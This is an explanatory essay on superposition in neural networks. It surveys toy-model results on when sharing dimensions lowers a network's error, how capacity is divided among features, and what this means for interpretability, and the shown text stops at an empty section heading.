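# Does training for capability push neural networks toward superposition and away from interpretable structure?

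## What superposition is, and the argument that capability leads to it

Superposition in a neural network means representing features of the input along overlapping directions from which a later computation can still read each feature's value. Usually there are more such features than the layer has dimensions. Superposition defeats the simplest way to understand a network, which is to go through the neurons one at a time and write down what each represents. Many researchers regard it as an ordinary product of training for performance. In their view, a network has a limited number of dimensions and can lower its error by representing more features in them, so training leads it to do this, and capable networks are hard to interpret by default.

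### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A neuron is one position in that list, and the layer's width is the number of positions. To compute its activation, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. In this literature, that function is usually the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

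Training sets the weights in those sums. A single number, the loss, measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes all the changes at once, and repeats this a very large number of times. Nobody specifies what any neuron should stand for. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out after training by examining the weights and activations.

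A list of m activations is also a point in a space of m dimensions, with one axis per neuron, and much of the theory is geometry in that space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Most of the theory supposes that each feature has its own direction, an arrow w, and that the activations are a sum of these arrows, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

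h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here h is the list of activations and f₁ to fₙ are the values of the n features. Word vectors gave an early and famous sign of this: subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". However, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review evidence that some concepts do not lie along single directions, and they call the linear picture "a useful approximation that holds in some settings".

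The claim that networks hold more features than dimensions depends on what counts as a feature, which is less settled than the formula suggests. If any function of the input counted, every layer would hold infinitely many features and the claim would be trivially true. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 study from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that definition too loose, because "cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. They also considered limiting features to properties that humans understand, but objected that a network might detect real structure that nobody has named. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. Under that definition, a small network in superposition is a noisy imitation of a larger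 one with a neuron for every feature, so the number of features in a layer depends partly on a hypothetical network.

A feature is sparse if it is absent from most inputs. Most patches of most photographs contain no dog's head, and most words in most texts have nothing to do with Martin Luther King. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about people with modest public profiles, including Elhage and colleagues themselves, who presumably appear far less than once per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Weight sparsity is a different property, the share of a network's weights that are exactly zero.

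### Overlapping directions that a network can still read

A space of m dimensions has room for at most m directions that are all perpendicular to one another. If a layer holds more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and overlap has a price when the network reads a feature back. The simplest readout measures how far the activations extend along the feature's own arrow. For arrows of length one, the reading for feature i is

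fᵢ + the sum, over every other feature j, of (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

where wᵢ · wⱼ, the dot product, is zero for perpendicular arrows and grows in size as they line up or point in opposite directions. Everything after fᵢ is interference: error that leaks in from other active features. In a wide layer each leak can be small. Only m directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular, within some fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with m.

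*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with three features in a plane. Their arrows are 120 degrees apart, so every pair has a dot product of −½. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, taking the dot product of the activations with each arrow gives readings of 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so all three features are recovered exactly from two dimensions. If two features are active at once with equal values, both readings come out at half strength. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and the activations are zero, just as they are when nothing is active, so no readout can tell those two inputs apart. The arrangement therefore works well only when the features rarely occur together.

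Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, turned the idea into a definition with two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if

- every feature in the set has a direction that is not perpendicular to that of at least one other feature in the set (overlap), and
- a single readout recovers the value of every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance ε (recoverability).

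They measure recovery by R², which is one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the feature's variance. A perfect readout scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The recoverability condition requires every feature to score at least 1 − ε. Without it, any set of random vectors would qualify, including one that had destroyed the information it was supposed to hold.

A linear readout, which uses only weighted sums, cannot recover three independent values from two dimensions, so the three arrows in the plane depend on the ReLU. Prieto and colleagues call this non-linear superposition. Shi and colleagues conclude that a failed linear test does not show that a feature is missing. Prieto and colleagues also describe linear superposition, which arises when features tend to occur together and interference helps. For example, "December" in a text makes "Christmas" more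 likely, so some leakage from one to the other improves the readout.

The two conditions can hold without there being more features than dimensions. For example, two arrows at 60 degrees in a plane overlap, and simple algebra recovers both values exactly, but there are only two features in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" only when there are more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues separate the question of whether features overlap from whether they outnumber dimensions by counting recoverable features per dimension, which cannot exceed one when the features are perpendicular. The argument about capability concerns layers where this number exceeds one.

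### Polysemantic neurons are a different thing

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, whatever the cause, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. "Polysemantic" does not mean the same thing as "in superposition", because rotating a set of orthogonal features away from the neuron axes can make the neurons polysemantic while the features stay orthogonal.

A layer of two neurons can represent two features, "in French" and "mentions a dog", by giving each its own neuron. The feature directions are then (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). French text now raises both neurons, and a mention of a dog raises the second and lowers the first. Anyone who studied these neurons one at a time would call both of them polysemantic. But the two directions are still perpendicular, so projecting the activations onto either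 one still gives the exact value of its feature, and rotating the directions back restores the original arrangement.

Whether anything in training favors the unrotated version depends on the part of the network. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, have a residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. No nonlinear function acts on its coordinates one by one, so one could rotate everything in it, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get identical outputs. The axes do matter inside a layer with a ReLU, because the function acts on each neuron's value separately, and it would turn the −0.71 into zero. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and they expect this to encourage features to line up with neurons, although features do not always do so.

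Monosemantic neurons and non-overlapping directions are therefore different goals. A layer that represents more features than it has neurons must have polysemantic neurons, because at least one neuron has to serve two features. But neurons can also be polysemantic when there is room for every feature. Rotation can cause this, and so can incidental polysemanticity, in which the random start of training, regularisation (an extra penalty in the loss) or noise leaves neurons mixed. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained models that could activate only one neuron at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found neurons with several meanings. A count of polysemantic neurons is thus weak evidence of superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

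### Where the idea came from

The modern idea of superposition grew out of work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined individual neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They could understand many of them. Some detected curves at a particular angle, and one detected dogs' heads from any side. But another fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these shared some subtle visual feature, the researchers generated images that activated the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with nothing in common between them.

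Elsewhere in the same network, Olah and colleagues found a layer with a neuron for cars, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no car neuron. Instead, the weights spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. The network had already separated cars from everything else before mixing them back in, so the mixture cannot come from a failure to tell cars from dogs. They conjectured that sharing saves neurons for other uses and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, but one circuit in one network cannot show how the mixing affected the loss.

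Two years later Elhage and colleagues, including Olah, studied the question in toy models small enough to check. They trained the models on artificial data whose features they had defined themselves, and found that the models stored more features than they had dimensions once the features were sparse enough. The mathematics is related to the older field of compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a mostly-zero list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. Researchers soon found neurons like the cat-and-car neuron in language models. In a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

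### The argument in five steps

Elhage and colleagues supply most of the material for the argument that capability leads to superposition, and they hedge their claims more than a bare list would show.

1. Useful features outnumber dimensions. Text and images have an enormous number of properties that would improve a prediction, most of them rare, while a layer has a fixed width. A network that kept every feature perpendicular to every other would have to leave most of them out. The incentive to share dimensions that results is capacity pressure.

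2. Sharing dimensions then lowers the loss. A feature left out costs something on each input where it would have helped, and a feature squeezed in costs interference. Sparse features seldom interfere with one another, and a nonlinear function can clear away part of what remains, so squeezing them in comes out ahead.

3. Gradient descent reaches the shared arrangement. A better set of weights may exist without training ever arriving at it. Small downhill steps from a random start have to lead there.

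4. The same holds for computation and for real models. A toy model can get by with storing values and handing them back. The layers of a language model must compute new features from old ones, on data whose features nobody has listed.

5. Sharing obstructs interpretation, and removing it costs performance. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, Olah and colleagues observe, one connection between them is effectively 25. And if sharing lowered the loss, a model of the same width trained without it should do worse. The performance lost, or the extra compute or parameters needed to make it good, is the interpretability cost.

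People often conflate three claims from this list: that superposition is useful, that gradient descent finds it, and that it prevents interpretation. Each needs different evidence. Whether superposition is useful depends on the best available arrangement of weights, and for a small enough model we can settle it by calculation. Whether gradient descent finds it depends on the initial weights and the path training takes. Training can miss a good arrangement in which features share neurons, or leave neurons responding to several features when sharing gains nothing. Whether superposition prevents interpretation depends on the interpreter's tools as well as on the network. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite activations as sparse combinations of many learned directions, to try to recover the features after training. If these work well enough, superposition makes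 interpretation laborious but doesn't prevent it.

The argument depends heavily on extending results from toy models to real ones. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their toy results that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. They are cautious because polysemantic neurons may have other causes, and because methods such as sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

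### How strong a conclusion

Even if all five steps hold to some degree, the conclusion has three versions that differ in strength, and evidence for a weak version does not support a strong one.

The strongest version of the argument is that no network of any design could match today's models without superposition. Evidence from ordinary networks cannot establish this, because unusual designs might behave differently, and a single competitive model without superposition would refute it. Elhage and colleagues do not hold this view. They expect that a model with a fixed number of neurons benefits from superposition, perhaps a lot, but they argue that the scarce resource is computation, not neurons. If a network used computation only for the neurons active on a given input, one could split a polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones without extra computation, and the advantage of sharing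 would probably vanish. Whether anyone can build such a network efficiently is an engineering question.

A more moderate version is that ordinary training yields superposition unless someone does something to prevent it. Barez and colleagues take roughly this position when they describe superposition as "a consequence of architectural permissiveness", meaning that standard designs place no limit on how features share neurons, so gradient descent can make features share them. The claim that networks are "hard to interpret by default" depends on this version and on the claim that sharing obstructs interpretation. This version could be true even if superposition were easy to prevent.

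The most modest version is that superposition is one common outcome among several, and that the data, the loss and the details of training determine which one a layer ends up with. Some layers might have many more features than neurons, while others have close to one feature per neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fits this version best. It reports that the neurons in language models' multilayer perceptrons, the layers where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and it uses those neurons directly to trace how a model computes its outputs. If neurons work that well, models are easier to interpret by default than the argument predicts. But the result is better evidence about how easily models can be interpreted than about whether their features are in superposition,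 because a small set of neurons can account for a behaviour even in a layer whose feature directions overlap.

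## When sharing dimensions lowers a model's error

The second step of the argument is that leaving a useful feature out of a layer raises the error more than fitting it in and accepting some interference. We can test this with arithmetic for storage, where a layer only has to hold feature values and give them back. Whether the claim is true depends as much on the kind of readout that recovers the features as on how often they occur together.

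### A model that stores features and returns them

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues is a network with one narrow layer. Its input x is a list of n feature values. The layer has m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and the network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to bring the output x′ close to x. Each feature in the artificial data is zero on most inputs, and otherwise takes a value anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The loss is the squared error, with a weight Iᵢ for the importance of each feature:

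L = the sum, over inputs and features, of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Importance represents how much a feature would help a real network. A detector for floppy ears helps a network tell dog breeds apart a great deal, while other detectors help much less.

Column i of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ that stores feature i. The readout uses the transpose of W, so the same direction also recovers the feature. The network represents feature i if wᵢ has length about 1, and has dropped it if the length is about 0. The entries of WᵀW are the dot products between these directions. The diagonal entries show how strongly the readout recovers each feature, and the off-diagonal entries show the interference between features.

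The bias b adds a constant to each reading. For a dropped feature, this constant is the network's entire output, and the best constant is the feature's average value. For features that share dimensions, a negative bias can cancel small amounts of interference from other features. Feature values in this data are never negative, so the ReLU always reduces error when it sets a negative reading to zero.

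### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Shi and colleagues store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

If neither feature is active, h is 0 and both readings are 0. If only the first is active, h is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0. If only the second is active, h is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1. The readout is correct in all three cases and fails only when both features are active. They then cancel, so h is 0 and the readings are two zeros instead of two ones. This squared error of 2 occurs on a share p² of inputs, so the expected error is 2p².

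The alternative is to give the dimension to the first feature, store it exactly, and predict zero for the second. That prediction is wrong whenever the second feature is active, so the expected error is p. With p = 0.05, dropping a feature gives an expected error of 0.05, ten times the 0.005 from sharing. Sharing has the lower expected error when 2p² is less than p, which means when p is below 1/2.

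Shi and colleagues note, though, that zero is a weak guess for the dropped feature. Predicting the feature's mean instead, which the toy model can do by setting its bias, lowers the error to p(1 − p). Sharing then gives a lower error only when p is below 1/3.

The ReLU readout isn't the best one either. When h is 0, either no feature is active or both are, and the probability that both are is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). A readout that returns this probability for each feature when h is 0 has a total error of 2p²(1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²). This is lower than p(1 − p), the error from dropping a feature, whenever (1 − 2p)² > 0. That holds at every p except 1/2, where the two errors are equal. Sharing can therefore give a lower error than dropping a feature even when the features are very common. At p = 0.9, h = 0 nearly always means that both features are active. The ReLU readout returns two zeros there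 and has a total error of 1.62, while the best readout has an error of about 0.02 and dropping a feature has an error of 0.09.

| Readout of the shared dimension | Guess for a dropped feature | Error of sharing at p = 0.05 | Error of dropping at p = 0.05 | Sharing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | zero | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | below p = 1/2 |
| ReLU | mean | 0.0050 | 0.0475 | below p = 1/3 |
| best possible | mean | 0.0050 | 0.0475 | at every p except 1/2 |
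| best linear | mean | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | never |

So the threshold depends on the readout as well as on how rare the features are. Storing the features differently could lower the error further. If h were x₁ + 2x₂, it would equal 0, 1, 2 or 3 in the four cases, and a readout that could tell these values apart would make no errors. Elhage and colleagues consider a similar way to pack two continuous values into one number. They doubt that networks use such schemes widely, because unpacking the values takes extra neurons and close approximations to sudden jumps, which gradient descent may have trouble learning. Whether sharing dimensions helps a network therefore depends on what its next layer can easily compute, which in a standard design is a weighted sum followed by a simple nonlinear function.

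### Why a linear model drops features instead

Without the ReLU, sharing has no advantage in this example. For every p, the best linear prediction of either feature from h = x₁ − x₂ explains half of that feature's variance. The unexplained halves of the two variances add up to p(1 − p), the same as the error from dropping one feature and guessing its mean.

Shi and colleagues show that for n uncorrelated features with equal variance σ², every linear readout from m dimensions has a total error of at least (n − m)σ². A network reaches this minimum by storing m features perfectly and dropping the rest, so overlap cannot lower the error further.

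Elhage and colleagues explain this with a formula for the loss of a linear network, which they adapted from earlier work on how such networks learn. Up to constants, it is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The first sum, called the feature benefit, falls as the network represents more features. The second, interference, grows as directions overlap. For two equally important features in one dimension, whose directions have squared lengths u and v, the formula simplifies to 1 + (u + v − 1)². Its minimum is 1, which the network can reach by storing one feature and dropping the other (u = 1, v = 0). Splitting the dimension between them can at best match this, and if one feature is even slightly more important, giving it the whole dimension is strictly better.

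The ReLU changes the result because it changes which inputs cause errors. In a linear network, one active feature produces a false reading on every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. These errors occur about as often as the features do, so they are of order p, like the error from leaving a feature out. The ReLU removes these errors when the overlap is negative. The remaining errors need two features to be active at once, so they are of order p².

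This reasoning also works in wider layers. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) starts with m features on m perpendicular directions and adds one more feature directly opposite an existing one. Active features in their data take values between 0 and 2. If each feature is active on 0.5% of inputs, adding the extra feature removes about 0.0066 of error and introduces about 0.00003. So for rare, independent and equally important features with a ReLU readout, the best arrangement always includes some sharing.

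### Three and five features in a plane

Three features can also share a plane as a triangle of directions 120 degrees apart. A ReLU readout recovers them exactly unless two or more are active at once. If the features are independent and each is on with probability p and otherwise off, the expected error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³, or 0.0039 at p = 0.05. At the same p, the error is 0.005 if two of the features form an opposite pair and the third has its own dimension, and 0.0475 if one feature is dropped. The triangle has the lowest error of these arrangements whenever p is below 1/3.

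The triangle's three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three features leaves h unchanged. Its total failure when all three features are equally active is one case of this problem. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with red, green and blue as the three features. A dark red (one third red) lands on the same point as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue), so no readout can tell them apart. But if at most two of the primary colours are present at once, each point represents exactly one colour.

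With five features in a plane, the negative bias becomes necessary. The directions of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each has a dot product of about 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The ReLU removes the negative leaks but leaves the positive ones. A network can remove those too if its directions are about 1.2 units long and every bias is −0.45. An active feature with value 1 then gives a reading of 1, and every other reading is zero. But the bias also shrinks weaker signals, so a feature with value 0.5 gives a reading of about 0.28. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found only a slight negative bias in a trained pentagon, with slightly longer directions to compensate.

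Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove guarantees for this mechanism in a layer with m neurons, using on/off features and a readout that only has to find which features are active, not their exact values. If features switch on independently, and their directions are evenly spread with little overlap, the readout succeeds with high probability as long as the expected number of active features is at most of order m/log n. The guarantee is much weaker if the readout has to succeed for every possible combination of active features. It then covers only about √m active features, or about 100 in a layer with 10,000 neurons.

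### Dedicated, shared or dropped

Real features differ in importance, so a network might share some dimensions and reserve others. Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often the features were active. They compared the results with exact losses for the three obvious arrangements: keeping only the first feature, keeping only the second, and storing both in opposite directions.

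The result is a diagram with three regions, like the diagrams that physicists draw for ice, water and steam. When the features are common, the dimension goes to the more important one and the network drops the other. When they are rare, they share it. In between, the boundary depends on importance. With graded values, and with the bias supplying the mean of a dropped feature, dropping the second feature costs I(p/3 − p²/4), where I is its importance, and sharing costs (1 + I)p²/6. For I up to 1, sharing therefore wins when

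p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

If the two features are equally important, this gives a threshold of about 0.57. That is higher than the 1/3 for on/off features because a collision between graded values usually destroys only part of the information, leaving the difference between them. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to 0.16, because sharing damages both features equally often and the benefit of representing the minor one seldom outweighs the damage to the major one.

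As p crosses the boundary, a different arrangement of weights becomes the best one. The lowest achievable loss remains continuous, though its slope changes abruptly, while the direction of the second feature jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. They see some hope in it because, if superposition has a sharp boundary, there may be conditions under which a network has none at all.

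Two comments published with their study qualify the diagram. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved exactly the case without a bias and found a fourth outcome, in which common and important features both point the same way with a length of about 0.71. In the on/off example, each reading is then the average of the two features, which is right when both or neither are active and off by one half otherwise, so the expected error is p(1 − p). This is less than the error of p from dropping a feature without a bias, and above p = 1/3 it is also less than the error from using opposite directions. But the network stores only the sum of the features, which doesn't distinguish between them. Kshitij Sachan, of the research organisation Redwood Research, reported that the diagrams look quite different with other activation functions, which fits the finding that the threshold depends on the readout.

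The same outcomes appear in models with more features. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with five dimensions on 20 features, each less important than the last. On dense data, the model gave each of the top five features its own dimension. As the data became sparser, the less important features began to share dimensions in opposite pairs, while the most important ones kept their own. On the sparsest data, all 20 features shared dimensions.

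Guo and colleagues studied the model at a larger scale, with 10,000 equally important features and about 50 active on each input. Narrow layers represented some features and dropped the rest, even though all of them were statistically identical, while wider layers represented every feature. Dropping a feature adds the same loss at any width, but interference falls as the layer widens, so beyond some width, storing every feature gives a lower loss than dropping any. With n features and E of them active on average, this threshold grows in proportion to E log(n/E), which is about 265 here, up to a constant factor. Extra width lowers the loss only slowly below the threshold, but above it the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to width. The represented features outnumbered the dimensions both below and above the threshold, so a layer that drops many features can still be in superposition.

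### The shapes that features form

When every feature is equally rare and important, their directions often settle into regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity, and measured the average number of dimensions per represented feature. As sparsity changed, this average stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range, where the features formed opposite pairs. When they looked at individual features, they also found triangles (three features in two dimensions), tetrahedra (four in three), pentagons (five in two) and square antiprisms (eight in three, like a cube with one face twisted).

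Several of these shapes solve the Thomson problem of how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves to stay as far apart as possible. This is because, when all represented features have directions of length one and only one feature is active at a time, minimising the loss amounts to spreading points over a sphere, with interference in place of electrical repulsion. A 30-dimensional layer still breaks up into small shapes in perpendicular subspaces. A feature then interferes only with the few others in its own shape, so several leaks are less likely to add up in one reading.

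Small differences between features distort the shape their directions form, and larger differences produce a different shape. When five features formed a pentagon, making one rarer caused the other four directions to move toward it. Once it was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the best arrangement was two opposite pairs, with the rare feature dropped. Real features differ much more than this, and Elhage and colleagues describe the geometry as in some ways "too elegant to be true" and probably in part a quirk of the toy model.

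### Features that occur together

So far the features have been independent, but in real data they aren't. Suppose again that two on/off features are each active with probability p, and let q be the probability that both are active. Storing them in opposite directions gives an expected error of 2q, so if they never occur together, one dimension holds both without error. Positive correlation raises the error, but at p = 0.05, opposite directions still give less error than dropping one feature and guessing its mean until the second feature is present on nearly half of the inputs that contain the first.

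But before that point, giving both features the same direction becomes better. The error with McGrath's arrangement is p − q, which is lower than 2q when each feature occurs with the other more than a third of the time. It is also lower than the error from dropping a feature whenever the two are positively correlated. If they always occur together, one dimension again holds both exactly.

The experiments of Elhage and colleagues are consistent with this. Their networks put features that never occurred together in opposite directions. Features that always occurred together usually got perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring directions if there was not, and with still less room the network stored only their sum. In a model with ten dimensions and two bundles of ten features each, features were nearly perpendicular to others in their own bundle and overlapped with those in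 the other bundle. If language models did the same, features active in the same narrow context would interfere little with each other, even in a layer crowded with features.

Prieto and colleagues replaced the artificial data with text. Each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia articles, and the network has to compress this list into a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. The features are still known, because they are the words, but their correlations come from real text. The layout differs from the regular shapes above. Related words cluster together, and the months form a circle in calendar order because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same texts. A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although none of their directions were perpendicular.

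Interference can thus help a reading as well as damage it. When "Beatles" is the only word in the input, the network returns almost nothing for it. The network does much better in real passages because the other words add to the reading. On 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the reading was closer to the truth than it was for the word alone. Passages on similar subjects that don't mention the band produce the same interference, but there the negative bias and the ReLU suppress a false reading. Because it relies on the surrounding words, the network handles "Beatles" poorly in an unusual context.

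Which mechanism dominates depends on the width and on the training penalty. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on twelve features correlated in a circle, like the months. With fewer than six dimensions, a ReLU network learned the same circular layout as a linear one. With six to ten, it arranged the features in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave every feature its own direction. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours layouts that exploit correlation because they need less total weight. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires a direction of length about one for every feature, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. In a layout based on shared patterns, they add up to only about m, the number of dimensions.

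Correlation between features therefore reduces the error from overlap, but it also makes overlap weaker evidence that the network is short of dimensions. If twelve features vary in only two independent ways, two dimensions can represent them fully, and even a linear network will give them overlapping directions. A sensible layout also doesn't show that the network has stored each feature well. Prieto and colleagues found that words with an R² below 0.3 still landed in the right clusters, because the network had in effect replaced them with an estimate based on related words.

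### What the toy model assumes

The calculations support step 2 for storage when the readout is simple and nonlinear and the features are rare or seldom occur together. These conditions are fairly broad, but the calculations don't show that a language model's features meet them, because Elhage and colleagues built sparsity and a surplus of features into their data. Guo and colleagues also assume that each feature has one direction, and they leave open whether their results extend to other architectures and losses.

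The toy model's task is also simplified. The model has to return every feature value, and a small error on a feature adds little to its loss. A layer in a language model only has to supply what later layers use. Interference on a feature they ignore is harmless, but a slight error can matter a great deal if it changes which word the model predicts. These differences could favor either dropping features or having them share dimensions, and the balance may shift again when a layer has to compute new features as well as store existing ones.

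The toy model also fixes the list of features in advance, and in a real network a wrong list can create the appearance of superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add whole numbers from 0 to 112 on a clock with 113 hours, with 100 dimensions to represent each number. The network placed the numbers around circles and used their coordinates, the sines and cosines of a few angles. Treating each number as a feature would instead give a count of 113 features in 100 dimensions. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the coordinates and replaced the other dimensions, more than 90% of the total, with their averages, the network still got 94% of the sums right, compared with 3% when they removed the coordinates and kept everything else.

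## How limited width is divided among features

In the toy model, how much of a dimension a feature gets depends on its arrangement with other features. A feature in an opposite pair gets half a dimension, and one in a triangle gets two thirds. These exact fractions make capacity pressure an allocation problem, in which training divides a fixed total among many features that would each lower the loss by a different amount.

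### A fraction of a dimension

The capacity of feature i, whose direction is wᵢ, is

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i, whose term equals the numerator. So Cᵢ is 1 if wᵢ is perpendicular to every other direction, and it falls toward 0 as other directions overlap more with wᵢ. A dropped feature has capacity 0. Elhage and colleagues introduced this quantity as "feature dimensionality". Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) renamed it "capacity" in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* and built a theory of how networks should allocate it.

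In the triangle, each direction has a squared dot product of 1/4 with each of the other two, so its capacity is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3. The same calculation gives 3/4 for a tetrahedron and 2/5 for a pentagon. Capacity also depends on length. If two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, with squared lengths u and v, their capacities are u/(u + v) and v/(u + v), so the longer one has the larger share of the dimension.

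The simplest way to read feature i is to take the dot product of the hidden activations with wᵢ. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Cᵢ is also the share of that dot product's variance that comes from feature i, and the rest is interference from other features. In the triangle, a third of the variance is interference. A ReLU can remove much of it, so a low capacity doesn't mean that the network recovers the feature poorly.

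### Why the shares add up to at most the width

In each of these shapes, the capacities add up to the number of dimensions (3 × 2/3 = 2 and 5 × 2/5 = 2). Scherlis and colleagues prove geometrically that the total cannot exceed the width m.

The dot products of feature i's direction with all n feature directions form a vector in n dimensions, with one axis per feature. Cᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between this vector and axis i. The feature directions have only m coordinates, so all n of these vectors lie in one subspace of at most m dimensions. Within that subspace, the vector closest in angle to axis i is the projection of the axis's unit vector, so Cᵢ is at most the squared length of that projection. The squared lengths of all n projections add up to the dimension of the subspace, so the Cᵢ add up to at most m. For example, unit vectors along the three axes of a room have projections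 of squared length 1, 1 and 0 on the floor. Tilting the floor changes these numbers, but they still add up to 2.

A network can leave part of this total unused. For example, two arrows at 60 degrees in a plane have a capacity of 0.8 each, for a total of 1.6 out of a possible 2. The total reaches m only if the features fall into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces, with the arrows in each group spread evenly in a precise sense. Any list of capacities between 0 and 1 that adds up to m is possible, so geometry doesn't force a network to use the simple fractions that the regular shapes give.

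Trained toy models use nearly all of their width. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 toy models on 1,024 features, with widths from 16 to 512 and a wide range of sparsity. Across the runs, the features' capacities added up to approximately the full width, so at least in these models, giving one feature more capacity means taking it from another.

### The least possible overlap

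The limit on total capacity also sets a minimum on overlap. If all n directions have length one, the squared dot products of feature i with every feature, itself included, add up to 1/Cᵢ. The capacities average at most m/n, so these sums add up to at least n²/m over all features. Subtracting each feature's overlap with itself leaves a total of at least n(n − m)/m. Spread over all pairs, the average squared overlap is at least

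(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

The largest overlap between any two directions must be at least the square root of this number, which is called the Welch bound. The triangle meets this bound exactly. With n = 3 and m = 2, the formula gives 1/4, and every pair of directions in the triangle has an overlap of size 1/2.

When n is much larger than m, the square root is close to 1/√m, and adding features hardly changes it. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that language models represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. In 4,000 dimensions, the bound is 0.015 for 50,000 directions and 0.016 for 500,000.

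In a crowded layer, the number of features active at the same time matters more than the number stored. One active feature with value 1 typically adds an error of about 0.015 to the reading of another. If a hundred are active and their errors have random signs, the total error is about 0.15. The bound describes directions, though, and Shi and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly limit the error of a nonlinear readout.

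The directions can reach this minimum only if every pair overlaps equally, which is possible for at most m(m + 1)/2 directions. With more directions, some pairs must overlap more than others, and the loss determines which features get the directions with less overlap.

### Spending capacity where it lowers the loss most

Scherlis and colleagues treat dividing capacity among features as a constrained optimization problem. The network has m units of capacity, and each feature can receive any amount from 0 to 1. A feature's marginal return is how much a little more capacity for it would lower the loss.

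At the optimal allocation, all features with partial shares of capacity have the same marginal return. If one had a higher return than another, moving a little capacity to it from the other would lower the loss. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would return less than this common level, and a whole dimension if the last small amount still returns more.

Whether features get partial shares of capacity depends on how returns change as a share grows. If returns diminish, adding capacity to one feature eventually helps less than adding it to another, so the best allocation can spread capacity over several features. If returns increase, each transfer of capacity from one feature to another makes the next transfer in the same direction more beneficial. The best allocation then gives each feature either a full dimension or none, and superposition doesn't occur.

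This argument works for any definition of capacity under which more capacity never raises the loss and each allocation within the budget can be achieved by some set of weights.

A linear network falls between the two cases. If its features are equally important, minimising the linear loss given earlier over the lengths of the arrows leaves a loss equal to the number of features minus their total capacity. Each unit of capacity then lowers the loss by the same amount, whichever feature receives it, so sharing gives a linear network no advantage. Sharing can help only if the loss depends nonlinearly on capacity.

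### A model in which the threshold is exact

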